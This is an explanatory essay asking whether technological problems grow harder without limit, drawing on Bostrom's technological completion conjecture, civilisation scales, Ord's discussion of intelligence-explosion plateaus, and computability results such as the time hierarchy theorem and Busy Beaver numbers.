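# Whether the difficulty of problems has a ceiling, and what that means for technological progress

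## The question and the two views

Technological progress consists largely of solving problems, and solving one tends to expose others. Nobody knows whether there will always be a harder problem worth solving. If there is a hardest one, it may be just beyond what human engineers can do today, or far beyond it. The answer affects how much a civilisation would gain by becoming more capable than ours.

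A civilisation that has practised science and engineering for a million years longer than humanity might still be inventing new kinds of machines. Each problem its engineers solved would have led to harder ones that were also worth solving, and their machines from a thousand years ago would seem as primitive to them as a waterwheel does to us. Alternatively, they might have built every useful kind of machine that physics allows within a few centuries of reaching our stage, and made only more of the same kinds since then.

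The busy civilisation illustrates the infinite staircase view, which holds that for every level of ability, there are solvable, worthwhile problems that need a higher one. A level is a threshold of ability past which a new class of problems becomes solvable. An endless supply of problems that nobody could ever solve would not support the view, because greater ability would not help with them. Endless chores, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, would not support it either, because they take patience more than ability and hardly anyone wants the answers.

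The finished civilisation illustrates the few remaining levels view, that a small number of steps lie above present human engineering and that after them greater ability unlocks little that is new. Someone who holds this view can still expect fusion power, cures for most diseases and machines cleverer than any person, and deny only that many more such advances would follow.

The infinite staircase view has to mean that the problems higher up stay important, so "worthwhile" needs a fixed minimum. Otherwise the view is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the next level is worth one unit, the level after it half a unit, then a quarter, and so on without end. All the levels above the next one add up to just one more unit. A civilisation on such a staircase would climb forever, but it would soon have almost everything there was to gain.

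It also has to mean that more time cannot make up for a lack of ability. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* illustrates such a threshold with chimpanzees who live for a million years, have the best human teachers, and still never learn enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator. The essay also uses a staircase, but to rank minds. Whether minds could exist several steps above ours is a separate question from whether any worthwhile problems would require them. A mind two steps above ours might have the same list of useful machines to build as we do, and only finish it sooner.

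Both labels are descriptions, not the names of schools of thought. The business author Geoffrey Moore wrote a book called *The Infinite Staircase*, but it covers a different subject. Simon & Schuster's *Geoffrey Moore* page lists its subtitle as *What the Universe Tells Us About Life, Ethics, and Mortality*.

### Tall staircases and mixed ones

The two views do not cover every possibility. The few remaining levels view claims that the levels end soon, but rejecting the infinite staircase only implies that they end somewhere. An intermediate position, the tall but finite staircase, is that they end very far above us. If four million levels remained, anyone planning for the next ten thousand years could treat the staircase as endless.

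One reason to take this position seriously is that a closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He is discussing cyclical theories of history, but the same reasoning applies to problems. If a civilisation can never leave some finite region, and that region has finitely many states, its supply of new problems must run out. The number of states could still be so vast that this would take longer than any period we care about.

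Even a civilisation that lasted forever might not make endless technological progress, because it could finish designing its machines early on and spend eternity running them. In *Infinite In Some Directions*, Kelly recounts a calculation that the physicist Freeman Dyson published in 1979. Dyson found that life and its technology need never run out of energy if the universe keeps expanding and cooling and they spread out and slow down. Astronomers have since learned that the expansion is speeding up, which makes his result doubtful.

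The difficulty of problems may also have a ceiling in some fields but not in others. Mathematicians could still have theorems of every difficulty to prove after engineers had run out of new machines to build with them. Willems (2025) takes a position close to this in *Beyond the Plateau*, holding that the number of possible discoveries is infinite but the number of meaningful ones is not. Willems uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and writes that a proof would leave most technology unchanged because engineers have already built working systems that assume the hypothesis. This may undervalue a proof, since new methods of proof sometimes have uses that the theorem itself does not.

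Willems adds that a civilisation may know roughly where harder problems lie but be unable to pay to solve them. From the outside, this would look much as if no harder problems existed. For example, physicists could build a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva, with a ring 100 kilometres round. A ring of 10,000 kilometres is almost certainly out of reach, and Willems estimates that even that would be many orders of magnitude too small to detect the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity.

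### The technological completion conjecture

The best-known statement about where technology ends up is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture: if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom uses "technology" for any useful information that people can pass on, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

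The idea behind the conjecture is that the order of research does not matter in the long run. Funding one field ahead of another brings some capabilities sooner. But general progress in instruments and understanding continues, and eventually even a neglected technology becomes easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. In a footnote, Bostrom compares the possible capabilities to a box of "large but finite volume" and research effort to sand. How you pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills.

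Bostrom names two ways this could be false. Physics might permit some capability that is so hard to develop that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued.

The conjecture applies only if research efforts continue, so it does not cover a civilisation that dies out, collapses or gives up research. A halt in progress is therefore evidence that few levels remain only when people were still trying to advance.

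The conjecture concerns which capabilities a persistent civilisation will reach and doesn't specify how many levels there are on the way. The box could be full in two hundred years or in two hundred million. Taken strictly, the conjecture is even compatible with an infinite staircase. Someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and never stops will reach every whole number, but will never have reached them all. Similarly, every possible capability might arrive at some date without there being a date by which all of them have arrived. Only the finite box rules this out, and the conjecture uses the box as an illustration rather than a premise.

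The qualifier "important basic" also matters. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short encyclopedia entry that also traces the idea through Bostrom's later work, omits it and states the conjecture for all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Without the qualifier, even a new shape of teaspoon counts as a further capability, so the list is endless for a trivial reason.

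Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for having capabilities close to the most that physics allows, which is roughly the condition of a civilisation whose box is full. Bostrom (2024) still uses the term in *Deep Utopia*, a book about life in what he calls a "solved world", where people no longer need to work for any practical purpose and have to find other sources of motivation. Believers in an infinite staircase can accept that physics limits particular quantities, such as how fast a signal travels, but they have to deny that a civilisation at all those limits would have nothing important left to invent.

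Bostrom argues against one kind of early stop, in which technology levels off somewhat above today's level but short of a "posthuman condition", meaning a radical change in such things as population size, life expectancy or people's control over what they experience. He thinks physical law is unlikely to cause this, because the laws we know appear to permit such a condition. Difficulty alone would not cause it either if the work divides into feasible steps, since a long sequence of them only takes a long time. The obstacle would have to be of another kind, such as a need for enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. It would also have to block every route at once, through biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. The remaining possible cause is a decision to stop,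 which would have to be worldwide and permanent.

Bostrom's argument is a good one against a standstill near the present, but it is much weaker against the view that few levels remain. It concerns how far human life will change, and a few discoveries could change it a great deal. If two or three more breakthroughs gave people thousand-year lives and minds running on computers, Bostrom would be right about the posthuman condition, but there might be very little left to discover. The argument also assumes that each step is feasible, while the question about levels is whether some steps need more ability than people will ever have, however long they work.

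### Who leans which way

Few authors address the question in exactly these terms, and most who come close are writing mainly about something else.

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, is the best-known proponent of endless progress. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people will always have problems, that these problems can be solved, and that the growth of knowledge therefore has no natural end. His position fits the infinite staircase view, except that he thinks the higher steps require more knowledge, not a kind of mind that humans could never match.

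Kaarel Hänni, who writes about the nature of thinking and about aligning AI with human aims, holds that mathematics, the understanding of thought and the invention of useful technology are either all infinite or all finite. Hänni thinks they are infinite, meaning that more of importance always remains to be achieved than has been achieved so far. If that is right, the mixed position described in the last few pages is ruled out, because endless mathematics would mean endless engineering too.

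Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, took the other side in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). In a 1970 review, the chemist Richard Dickerson called it "really two independent books". One is an insider's history of molecular genetics, titled "The Rise and Fall of Molecular Genetics". The other takes the idea that a field can run its course and applies it to progress in general.

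According to Salon (1996), Stent's book gripped the science journalist John Horgan with the fear that the great era of science was over, and he wrote *The End of Science* (1996) as a result. Horgan's claim is narrower than the title. The introduction to *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (Horgan 1997) limits it mainly to pure science, as opposed to applied science, technology and medicine, and a passage quoted by UnHerd (2018) likewise separates the effort to understand nature from the effort to manipulate it. Horgan therefore leans towards the view that few levels remain in fundamental physics and biology. An end to fundamental discovery would not by itself end invention, because engineers could go on finding new uses for known laws.

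The plainest statement about technology itself comes from *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, in which the astrophysicist Robin Corbet (2025) asks why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. Corbet assumes that technology has a limit. In this scenario, other civilisations may be much more advanced than ours, but they have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity and rely on no unknown laws of physics. If levels are leaps of that size, none remain, which is a stricter limit than the few remaining levels view requires. Corbet gives some reasons for the limit but adopts it as a premise to see what would follow, and does not prove it.

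### What each view predicts

The views lead to somewhat different expectations. All of them are consistent with progress stopping within a single method. Chipmakers may stop shrinking transistors because transistors cannot get much smaller, while some other kind of computer still has much room to improve. The infinite staircase and the tall but finite one are also the same near us and differ only far up, so evidence from the next few decades can count against a short staircase much more easily than it can distinguish a tall one from an endless one.

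| | Infinite staircase | Tall but finite staircase | Few remaining levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | However able a system is, a more able one can solve further problems of practical importance. | Gains continue far beyond human ability and then run out. | Soon after the human level, more ability mostly brings the same answers faster and cheaper. |
| **Engineering** | New kinds of machine keep appearing, even after particular measures of performance reach their physical limits. | The best possible machines are vastly better than ours, and the way to them runs through many new kinds. | A few more generations of design bring most useful machines close to their final form. Later changes are in number, size and cost. |
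| **Physics** | Either new laws keep opening up new kinds of engineering, or the known laws allow important inventions without end. | The laws that matter may be finite in number, even already known, but their uses are far from exhausted. | Physicists already know nearly all the laws that machines can exploit, and later discoveries bring no leap like the one electricity brought. |

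## What counts as a harder problem, a level and a ceiling

Two people could agree on every fact about technology and still disagree about whether few levels remain, because they mean different things by "difficult" or count levels differently.

### Three senses of difficulty

A problem can be difficult because solving it takes a lot of computation, a very able mind, or years of research. Problems that need one of these often need the others too, but not always.

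Finding the factors of a 617-digit number takes an enormous amount of computation but very little ability. A schoolchild could learn one method that works, dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn. Much better methods exist, but they still take a lot of computation. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites a design for a quantum computer that could factor such a number in eight hours. It would need 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and draw about 125 megawatts.

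Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number takes a few lines and almost no computation, and a good student can follow it in minutes. But chimpanzees would probably never find it, even if they studied for a million years, so it requires more ability than the factoring does.

Research effort is another kind of difficulty. A team looking for a better battery material might test thousands of mixtures over ten years, although no single test takes unusual ability or much computation. Economists who study whether ideas are getting harder to find mostly measure research effort. A field could need more researchers every year without needing cleverer ones, so rising effort does not by itself show that there are further levels.

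The infinite staircase view is about the least ability that a problem requires, which depends on how much computation is available. A program with no insight could find any proof by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one. For a proof of 1,000 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 20, it might have to check about 10¹³⁰⁰ strings, which no computer could ever do. With a shorter proof or a faster machine, brute force sometimes works. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. So the least ability a problem requires has to be defined for a given limit on time and computation, and it may be much lower when the limit is raised.

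### Ceilings on different things

Noughts and crosses has a ceiling on difficulty, because once you can play it perfectly, being cleverer doesn't help. This doesn't put a ceiling on ability, since a chess grandmaster is still more able than a child who has mastered noughts and crosses. Ability might also have a ceiling while difficulty had none, if there were endless problems that no possible mind could solve.

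A ceiling on performance limits some measured quantity. For example, a solar panel cannot turn more than 100% of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity. Engineers who got close to that limit could still have hard problems in making panels cheaper or longer-lasting.

Economic output may have a ceiling too. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years and reach 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

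Energy use would hit a limit sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that growth of 2.3% a year would take up the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, the waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years.

The obvious objection is that value can grow without using more matter, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* answers this with extremely generous assumptions. Suppose that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy became a person who had a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would pass even this total in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting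 that only makes the date about 116 years earlier.) The calculation makes 10,000 years of steady growth very hard to believe in, though Karnofsky says it does not prove that such growth is impossible.

This calculation doesn't put a ceiling on difficulty, because it holds whether or not engineers still have harder problems to solve. But it does restrict what those problems could be like. If every new level raised output by some fixed amount, endless levels would mean unlimited output. So if levels are endless but output is capped, solutions must be valuable for some other reason, such as preventing a loss. For example, a civilisation at maximum output might face diseases that keep evolving around its cures. Each new cure could be harder to find than the last, and worth a large part of the economy because the economy would shrink without it, yet output would never rise.

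Output can also grow without anyone solving harder problems. A civilisation that copied its existing farms and factories onto a thousand planets would be much richer without having invented anything.

Karnofsky expects new scientific insights to run out as well as resources. That may be right, but counting atoms is not evidence for it.

### How the scale decides the shape of progress

There are two problems with measuring ability, which make it hard to settle the question by plotting ability over time and seeing whether the curve flattens.

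Minds are hard to rank by ability because intelligence is not a single quantity. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts this on behalf of people who worry about superintelligent machines. It adds that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. That seems right for large gaps. When the gap is small, neither mind may be more able overall, because each can solve problems that the other can't.

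The other problem remains even if everyone agrees on the order. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that we would still have to decide what numbers to assign, and that the numbers determine the shape of the curve. Ord's example is chess. Players have Elo ratings, which are a logarithm of the odds of winning: a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose that a chess program gains 100 points a year against an opponent who never improves. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

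| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its chance of winning has almost stopped rising.

A measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure a machine's average time between failures. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 10,000 is 99.99% reliable. If it stops failing, the average time between failures is infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%.

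Ord thinks this matters for the "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress used by the testing organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system never failed at tasks like those in the test. Other systems could still be far more capable, by doing harder tasks or using much less computation.

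Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Elo points and odds are similar in this sense, but time between failures and reliability are not. Switching between similar measures cannot change whether ability grows without limit, or whether it would reach infinity by a particular date. But it can change whether progress is linear, exponential or faster than exponential, and whether each year brings more progress than the last.

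A flattening curve is weak evidence that few levels remain, unless there is a reason to prefer the scale on which it flattens. Sometimes one scale is closer to what people care about. If you only care about winning chess games, the program's last 400 points added less than one percentage point to its win rate. But for an airline, going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe flights would prevent nine out of ten crashes.

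A score with a ceiling can also have endless levels below it. Reliability can rise from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and so on without ever reaching 100%. Some of the later steps matter a lot. If a machine needs all of its million parts to work, and each part is 99.99% reliable, it will almost never run. To run 99% of the time, it needs parts that fail only once in a hundred million uses.

### What makes one level rather than two

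One way to count levels in a game is to line up players so that each beats everyone lower down, and see how long the line can get. In *On Range of Skill*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2008) proved that the longest line for noughts and crosses has between 104,615 and 131,840 players, even if each player has to beat all the lower ones every time.

The players in the proof are rather artificial. Each follows a fixed recipe, steering towards a chosen ending and deliberately losing in positions that belong to players further up the line. If each player only has to win 55% of the time, another result in the paper implies that the line can contain over a million players, and with a small enough winning margin it can be as long as you like. The line can be this long even though many children reach the game's ceiling on performance.

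The number of levels also depends on what counts as one game. A forum post, *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, compares ordinary chess with a match of ten games and with a version in which a random draw usually decides the winner. The ten-game match has more levels than chess and the random version has fewer, although all three involve the same skill. A player with a 100-point rating lead wins 64% of single games but about 70% of best-of-three matches, which is what a 150-point lead would give in single games. One reader of the post adds that a contest to be the tallest would have about seven billion levels.

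The number of levels in technology also depends on how large each level is. Electricity could count as one level, or the telegraph, the electric motor, radio and the transistor could each count separately. Corbet's scenario, in which no leap comparable to electricity remains, uses very large levels. On that scale, someone who says only two levels remain may be predicting more change than the last two centuries brought.

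### Two scales for civilisations

The best-known scale for whole civilisations ranks them by how much power they use. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, with Type I for humanity's consumption at the time, Type II for the output of a star and Type III for the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. This allows fractions of a type:

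K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply was just over 600 exajoules in 2025, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so K is 7.28 divided by 10, or 0.73. Humanity would need about 500 times as much power to reach Sagan's Type I. It passed Kardashev's own Type I, about 4 × 10¹² watts, decades ago.

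The Kardashev scale (K) doesn't work well as a count of levels of ability. Gray's *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) puts humanity at 0.58 in 1800, so railways, antibiotics, aircraft and computers all fit into about 0.15 of a level. The scale also misses most of the progress in computing, because that came from using less energy per operation. Gurses finds that the energy per operation fell about five-trillionfold from ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to El Capitan, a recent supercomputer. K reflects only the rise in the world's power use, which was sixfold between 1950 and 2025.

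A civilisation could also move up the scale without solving any new kind of problem. Once it had worked out how to build and launch solar panels cheaply, it could get from Type I to Type II mainly by making ten billion times as many.

The number of levels left is also a matter of convention. Humanity is a little over two levels below Type III. If each level were a tenfold increase in power, which is just as natural, the gap would be almost 23 levels. If each were a doubling, it would be about 75. Humanity's rating also depends on the quantity measured. Gray applies the same formula to stored information, with bits in place of watts, and gets 1.2 or higher for humanity.

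The cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can control. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) traces the idea to Barrow's 1998 book *Impossibility*. The levels run from objects about our own size through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time, which he labels omega.

This is closer to a scale of ability, since controlling atoms takes more than a larger supply of ordinary tools. But the steps are very uneven. *Black Holes* (Vidal, 2011) gives each level a typical length. Going from genes to molecules means working with things 100 times smaller, while going from particles to space-time, also a single step, means working with things 10¹⁷ times smaller.

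People also disagree about where humanity stands. Barrow thought we had only just begun to control atoms and were struggling with nuclei. A later review by the astronomer Milan Ćirković put us at about the level of genes, which leaves five levels to go. Gurses counts a level as reached once someone can set one of its objects to a chosen state. Physicists can set the spin of a single electron, so by that definition we have already reached elementary particles and only omega remains. Whether we have one level left or five therefore depends on the definition of "control".

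A level can still contain hard problems after people reach it. Physicists positioned individual atoms in 1990, but nobody can build a living cell atom by atom, and there could be more hard problems between those two tasks than in all the steps on Barrow's scale. Gurses estimates that shrinking devices accounts for less than half of the improvement in energy per logic operation since 1950, measured in orders of magnitude. Much of the rest came with the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, both of which work by controlling electrons.

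You also can't add the levels on the two scales together, because that could count some of the same progress twice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that working with very small things can take a lot of energy, as it does in particle accelerators, so a civilisation may advance along both scales together.

A better test for a real boundary between two levels is whether more time, more people or more of the same equipment would get you across it. If they would, the two are one level and differ only in the amount of work. This test, like the definition of the least ability a problem requires, needs a fixed budget, and it may find no sharp boundaries. Ability might increase gradually, in which case there is no definite number of levels. The view that there are few levels would then have to become a view about how much remains to be gained from greater ability, which is the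 more important question anyway.

### Final ceilings and plateaus

Ord lists six points at which an AI that helps to design its own successors might stop improving. Most of the list also applies to any civilisation trying to become more capable. Some of the stops would be final, and others would be plateaus that a different method or more resources could end.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was unfair from the start, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems such as the weather. This ceiling is final, but it applies to reasoning. With better instruments and another thousand years of data, a perfect reasoner could solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Anyone who counts knowledge and tools as part of ability, as Deutsch does, can therefore accept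 a limit on intelligence and still believe that the levels never end.

The next limit is the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support. No new method could beat the best possible design for a computer powered by one star, so that limit is final, but a civilisation could raise its total by reaching more of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars. Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, so this temporary plateau could last a very long time. If the reachable supply of stars is finite, the total eventually reaches a final ceiling as well.

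The other four are plateaus. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Someone could get past either limit by inventing another kind of hardware or algorithm. An AI may also lack training data, particularly about skills that people find hard to put into words. More observation and experiment would usually supply the missing data, unless the information no longer exists. Finally, an AI might stall even earlier because of a weakness in the system that started the process, and a better starting system would get further.

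Ord separates all of these from limits on speed. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, progress may be slower than the most explosive models predict, but it doesn't have to stop.

A plateau can be hard to distinguish from a ceiling while you are on it. An engineer who knows only silicon may see every design approach the same limit, whether or not a better material exists. To show that a limit is a ceiling, you need an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

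## Problems of unlimited difficulty in mathematics and computing

In most fields, nobody can say what undiscovered methods might achieve. Mathematicians sometimes can, because they can prove facts about all possible computer programs. For example, they have proved that there is no hardest solvable problem, since for any solvable problem there is another that takes far more computation. This result resembles the infinite staircase view, but that view is about ability and problems worth solving, which the proof does not address.

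### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It is about Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on tapes of unlimited length. The problems are yes-or-no questions about a string of symbols, such as whether a number is prime. DTIME(g(n)) is the set of problems that some Turing machine can solve in at most a constant times g(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. In its modern form the theorem is:

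> If f(n) is time-constructible, g(n) is at least n, and g(n) log g(n) / f(n) tends to zero as n grows, then some problem is in DTIME(f(n)) but not in DTIME(g(n)).

A function f(n) is time-constructible if a machine can compute it in about f(n) steps, which lets the machine time itself. Familiar functions such as n³ and 2ⁿ qualify. If g(n) is n² and f(n) is n³, the ratio g(n) log g(n) / f(n) is 2 log n / n, which tends to zero. By the time hierarchy theorem, there is therefore a problem that a machine can solve in about n³ steps and that no machine can solve in about n².

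The proof constructs such a problem by making sure that every fast machine gets at least one input wrong, a technique called diagonalisation.

1. Write the rules of every Turing machine as a string of symbols, so that one machine can read the description of another. Allow any amount of meaningless padding at the end, so that every machine has descriptions as long as you like.
2. Build a machine D that does the following with an input x of length n. D works out f(n) and sets a timer for that many of its own steps. If x describes a machine M, D simulates what M would do with x, its own description, as input. If the simulation finishes before the timer runs out, D gives the opposite answer to M's. In every other case D answers no.
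3. The timer stops D after about f(n) steps, so the problem "Does D answer yes to x?" is in DTIME(f(n)).
4. Suppose that some machine M could solve the same problem in a constant times g(n) steps. Simulating a machine takes longer than running it, but a good simulator needs only about t log t steps of its own for t steps of M. D would therefore need a constant times g(n) log g(n) steps, which is less than f(n) once n is large enough.
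5. Give D a description of M with enough padding to make n that large. The simulation finishes in time, and D gives the opposite answer to M's. But if M solves the problem, it has to agree with D on every input. So M cannot exist.

The same argument works for n³ and n⁴, for n⁴ and n⁵, and for any power of n and 2ⁿ. For any limit on running time that a computer could calculate, some solvable problem takes longer to solve.

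The problems in the theorem take longer and longer to solve, but they all require the same level of ability. D is a short program that any patient person could follow with a pencil, and a genius could not do much better, because the theorem rules out every method that is much faster.

### The halting problem and the Busy Beaver

Removing the timer from D turns a hard problem into an impossible one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could do this. Then you could write a program C that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If p would stop, C runs for ever; otherwise, C stops. Given its own text, C would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

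Turing proved only that, for some problems, no single method works in every case. Finding such a method is impossible, so it can't be a step in a series of ever harder problems that people solve one by one. But people can still settle individual cases, and these come closer to such a series than the problems in the hierarchy theorem do.

The Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, orders Turing machines by their number of states, n (a state is roughly a group of rules). Some machines with n states and two symbols never stop when started on a blank tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops.

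| States | S(n) | Year of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1962 |
| 2 | 6 | 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |

No program can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that holds the record. Proving that no other machine beats it took another 35 years, because someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops. There are nearly 17 trillion of them, though skipping duplicates and rules that never come into play cuts the list to about 181 million. An online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, wrote programs that recognise common ways of running for ever, such as returning to an earlier arrangement or repeating the same pattern further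 along the tape. A few machines fitted none of these patterns and needed individual proofs. In 2024 a contributor who goes by mxdys completed the full proof, which the proof checker Coq verified.

The sixth value is far larger. In June 2025 mxdys proved that S(6) is more than 2↑↑↑5. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of powers of two, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height is itself the value of a tower 65,536 twos high.

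Finding S(6) exactly also requires determining whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. It starts from 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever. But when researchers found it in 2024, they knew of no method that could prove this.

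Anyone who wants to keep finding values for problems like these will repeatedly need new ideas, not just more time, because any fixed method that never makes a mistake must fail on some machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, uses this in arguing that interesting problems never run out.

A more able mind might not always be able to take the next step. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If they don't, nobody can use them to prove the value of S(745). Such a mind would need new axioms, and might have no reliable way to tell which were true.

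In 1936, Kurt Gödel observed a related effect that avoids this difficulty because it concerns theorems that people could already prove. Moving to a stronger system of reasoning can shorten some proofs by any chosen factor, so on some problems a good enough idea can help more than any given amount of computation. This comes much closer to supporting the infinite staircase view, although the theorems need not be useful.

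### Whether natural problems are as varied

The problem in the hierarchy theorem is contrived. Nobody wanted to know what D would answer until someone needed D for a proof. Most problems that people had already wanted to solve fall into a few classes:

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of n | Finding the shortest road between two towns |
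| NP | Problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Filling in a large sudoku |
| NP-complete | The hardest problems in NP. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. | Deciding whether a tour of many cities can be shorter than a given length |
| PSPACE-complete | The hardest problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory | Deciding who wins from a position in Hex, on a board of any size |
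| EXP-complete | The hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time | The same for chess, on a board of any size |

Everything in P is also in NP, everything in NP is in PSPACE, and everything in PSPACE is in EXP. The hierarchy theorem proves that P and EXP differ, so at least one of these classes must be larger than the one before it, but the theorem doesn't show which. Someone who thinks few levels of difficulty remain could point out that this looks more like a short series of levels than an endless one.

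Some natural problems are much harder, though, so extreme difficulty isn't limited to contrived ones. Engineers use diagrams called Petri nets to model factories and software in which many things happen at once. They often need to know whether a system can get from one given state to another. In 2021 Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, and separately Jérôme Leroux, proved that the time needed to answer this question in the worst case grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2^(2ⁿ).

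Complexity classes describe how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the size of its input, not how much ability the problem requires. Finding the shortest tour of ten cities is therefore in the same class as finding the shortest tour of ten million. Even if there are few classes, many problems could still require more ability than we have.

Another, more natural sequence of problems might be endless. A chip designer may want to know whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the right output for every possible input. This question has the form "is there … such that for every …", and adding more layers gives questions that seem harder. A chess player, for example, looks for a move such that, for every reply, there is another good move. The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by the number of these layers. Most experts think it goes on for ever, but nobody has proved it. If two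 neighbouring levels were equal, every level above them would equal them too, and if P equals NP, every level equals P.

A collapse would not affect the time hierarchy theorem, which is proved. But it would weaken the infinite staircase view, because what looks like an endless series of harder kinds of design problem would turn out to contain only a few.

### Turing-completeness

Perhaps the only threshold that matters is Turing-completeness, which we passed long ago. A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Even the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off by a few simple rules, is Turing-complete. Charles Babbage's 1830s design for a mechanical computer would have been too if its memory could grow. Nobody has found a physical process that can compute anything a Turing machine can't, so a person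 with a pencil and endless paper could in principle work out anything that the most advanced alien computer could.

The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that real minds have limited time and paper. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilisation. No such ant will ever exist, and Gwern adds that even if one did, the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant.

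The reply is right about levels of ability, because they depend on how much time and computation are available, which Turing-completeness ignores. But as far as anyone knows, Turing-completeness does rule out another jump like the one from an adding machine to a computer. Further levels in computing would have to come from doing the same computations faster or finding better ways to do them.

### Approximate answers to finite cases

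Engineers usually need a good answer to the case they are working on rather than an exact answer to every case of a problem. This matters to both views.

The author Ramez Naam has argued that the difficulty of designing better minds probably rises steeply, so smarter machines would soon gain little from further improvement. In Gwern's breakdown of the general argument, most tasks that call for intelligence belong to hard classes of problems, and people can solve only small instances of them. A better mind would therefore solve only slightly larger instances, for slightly greater rewards that would make little difference in the long run.

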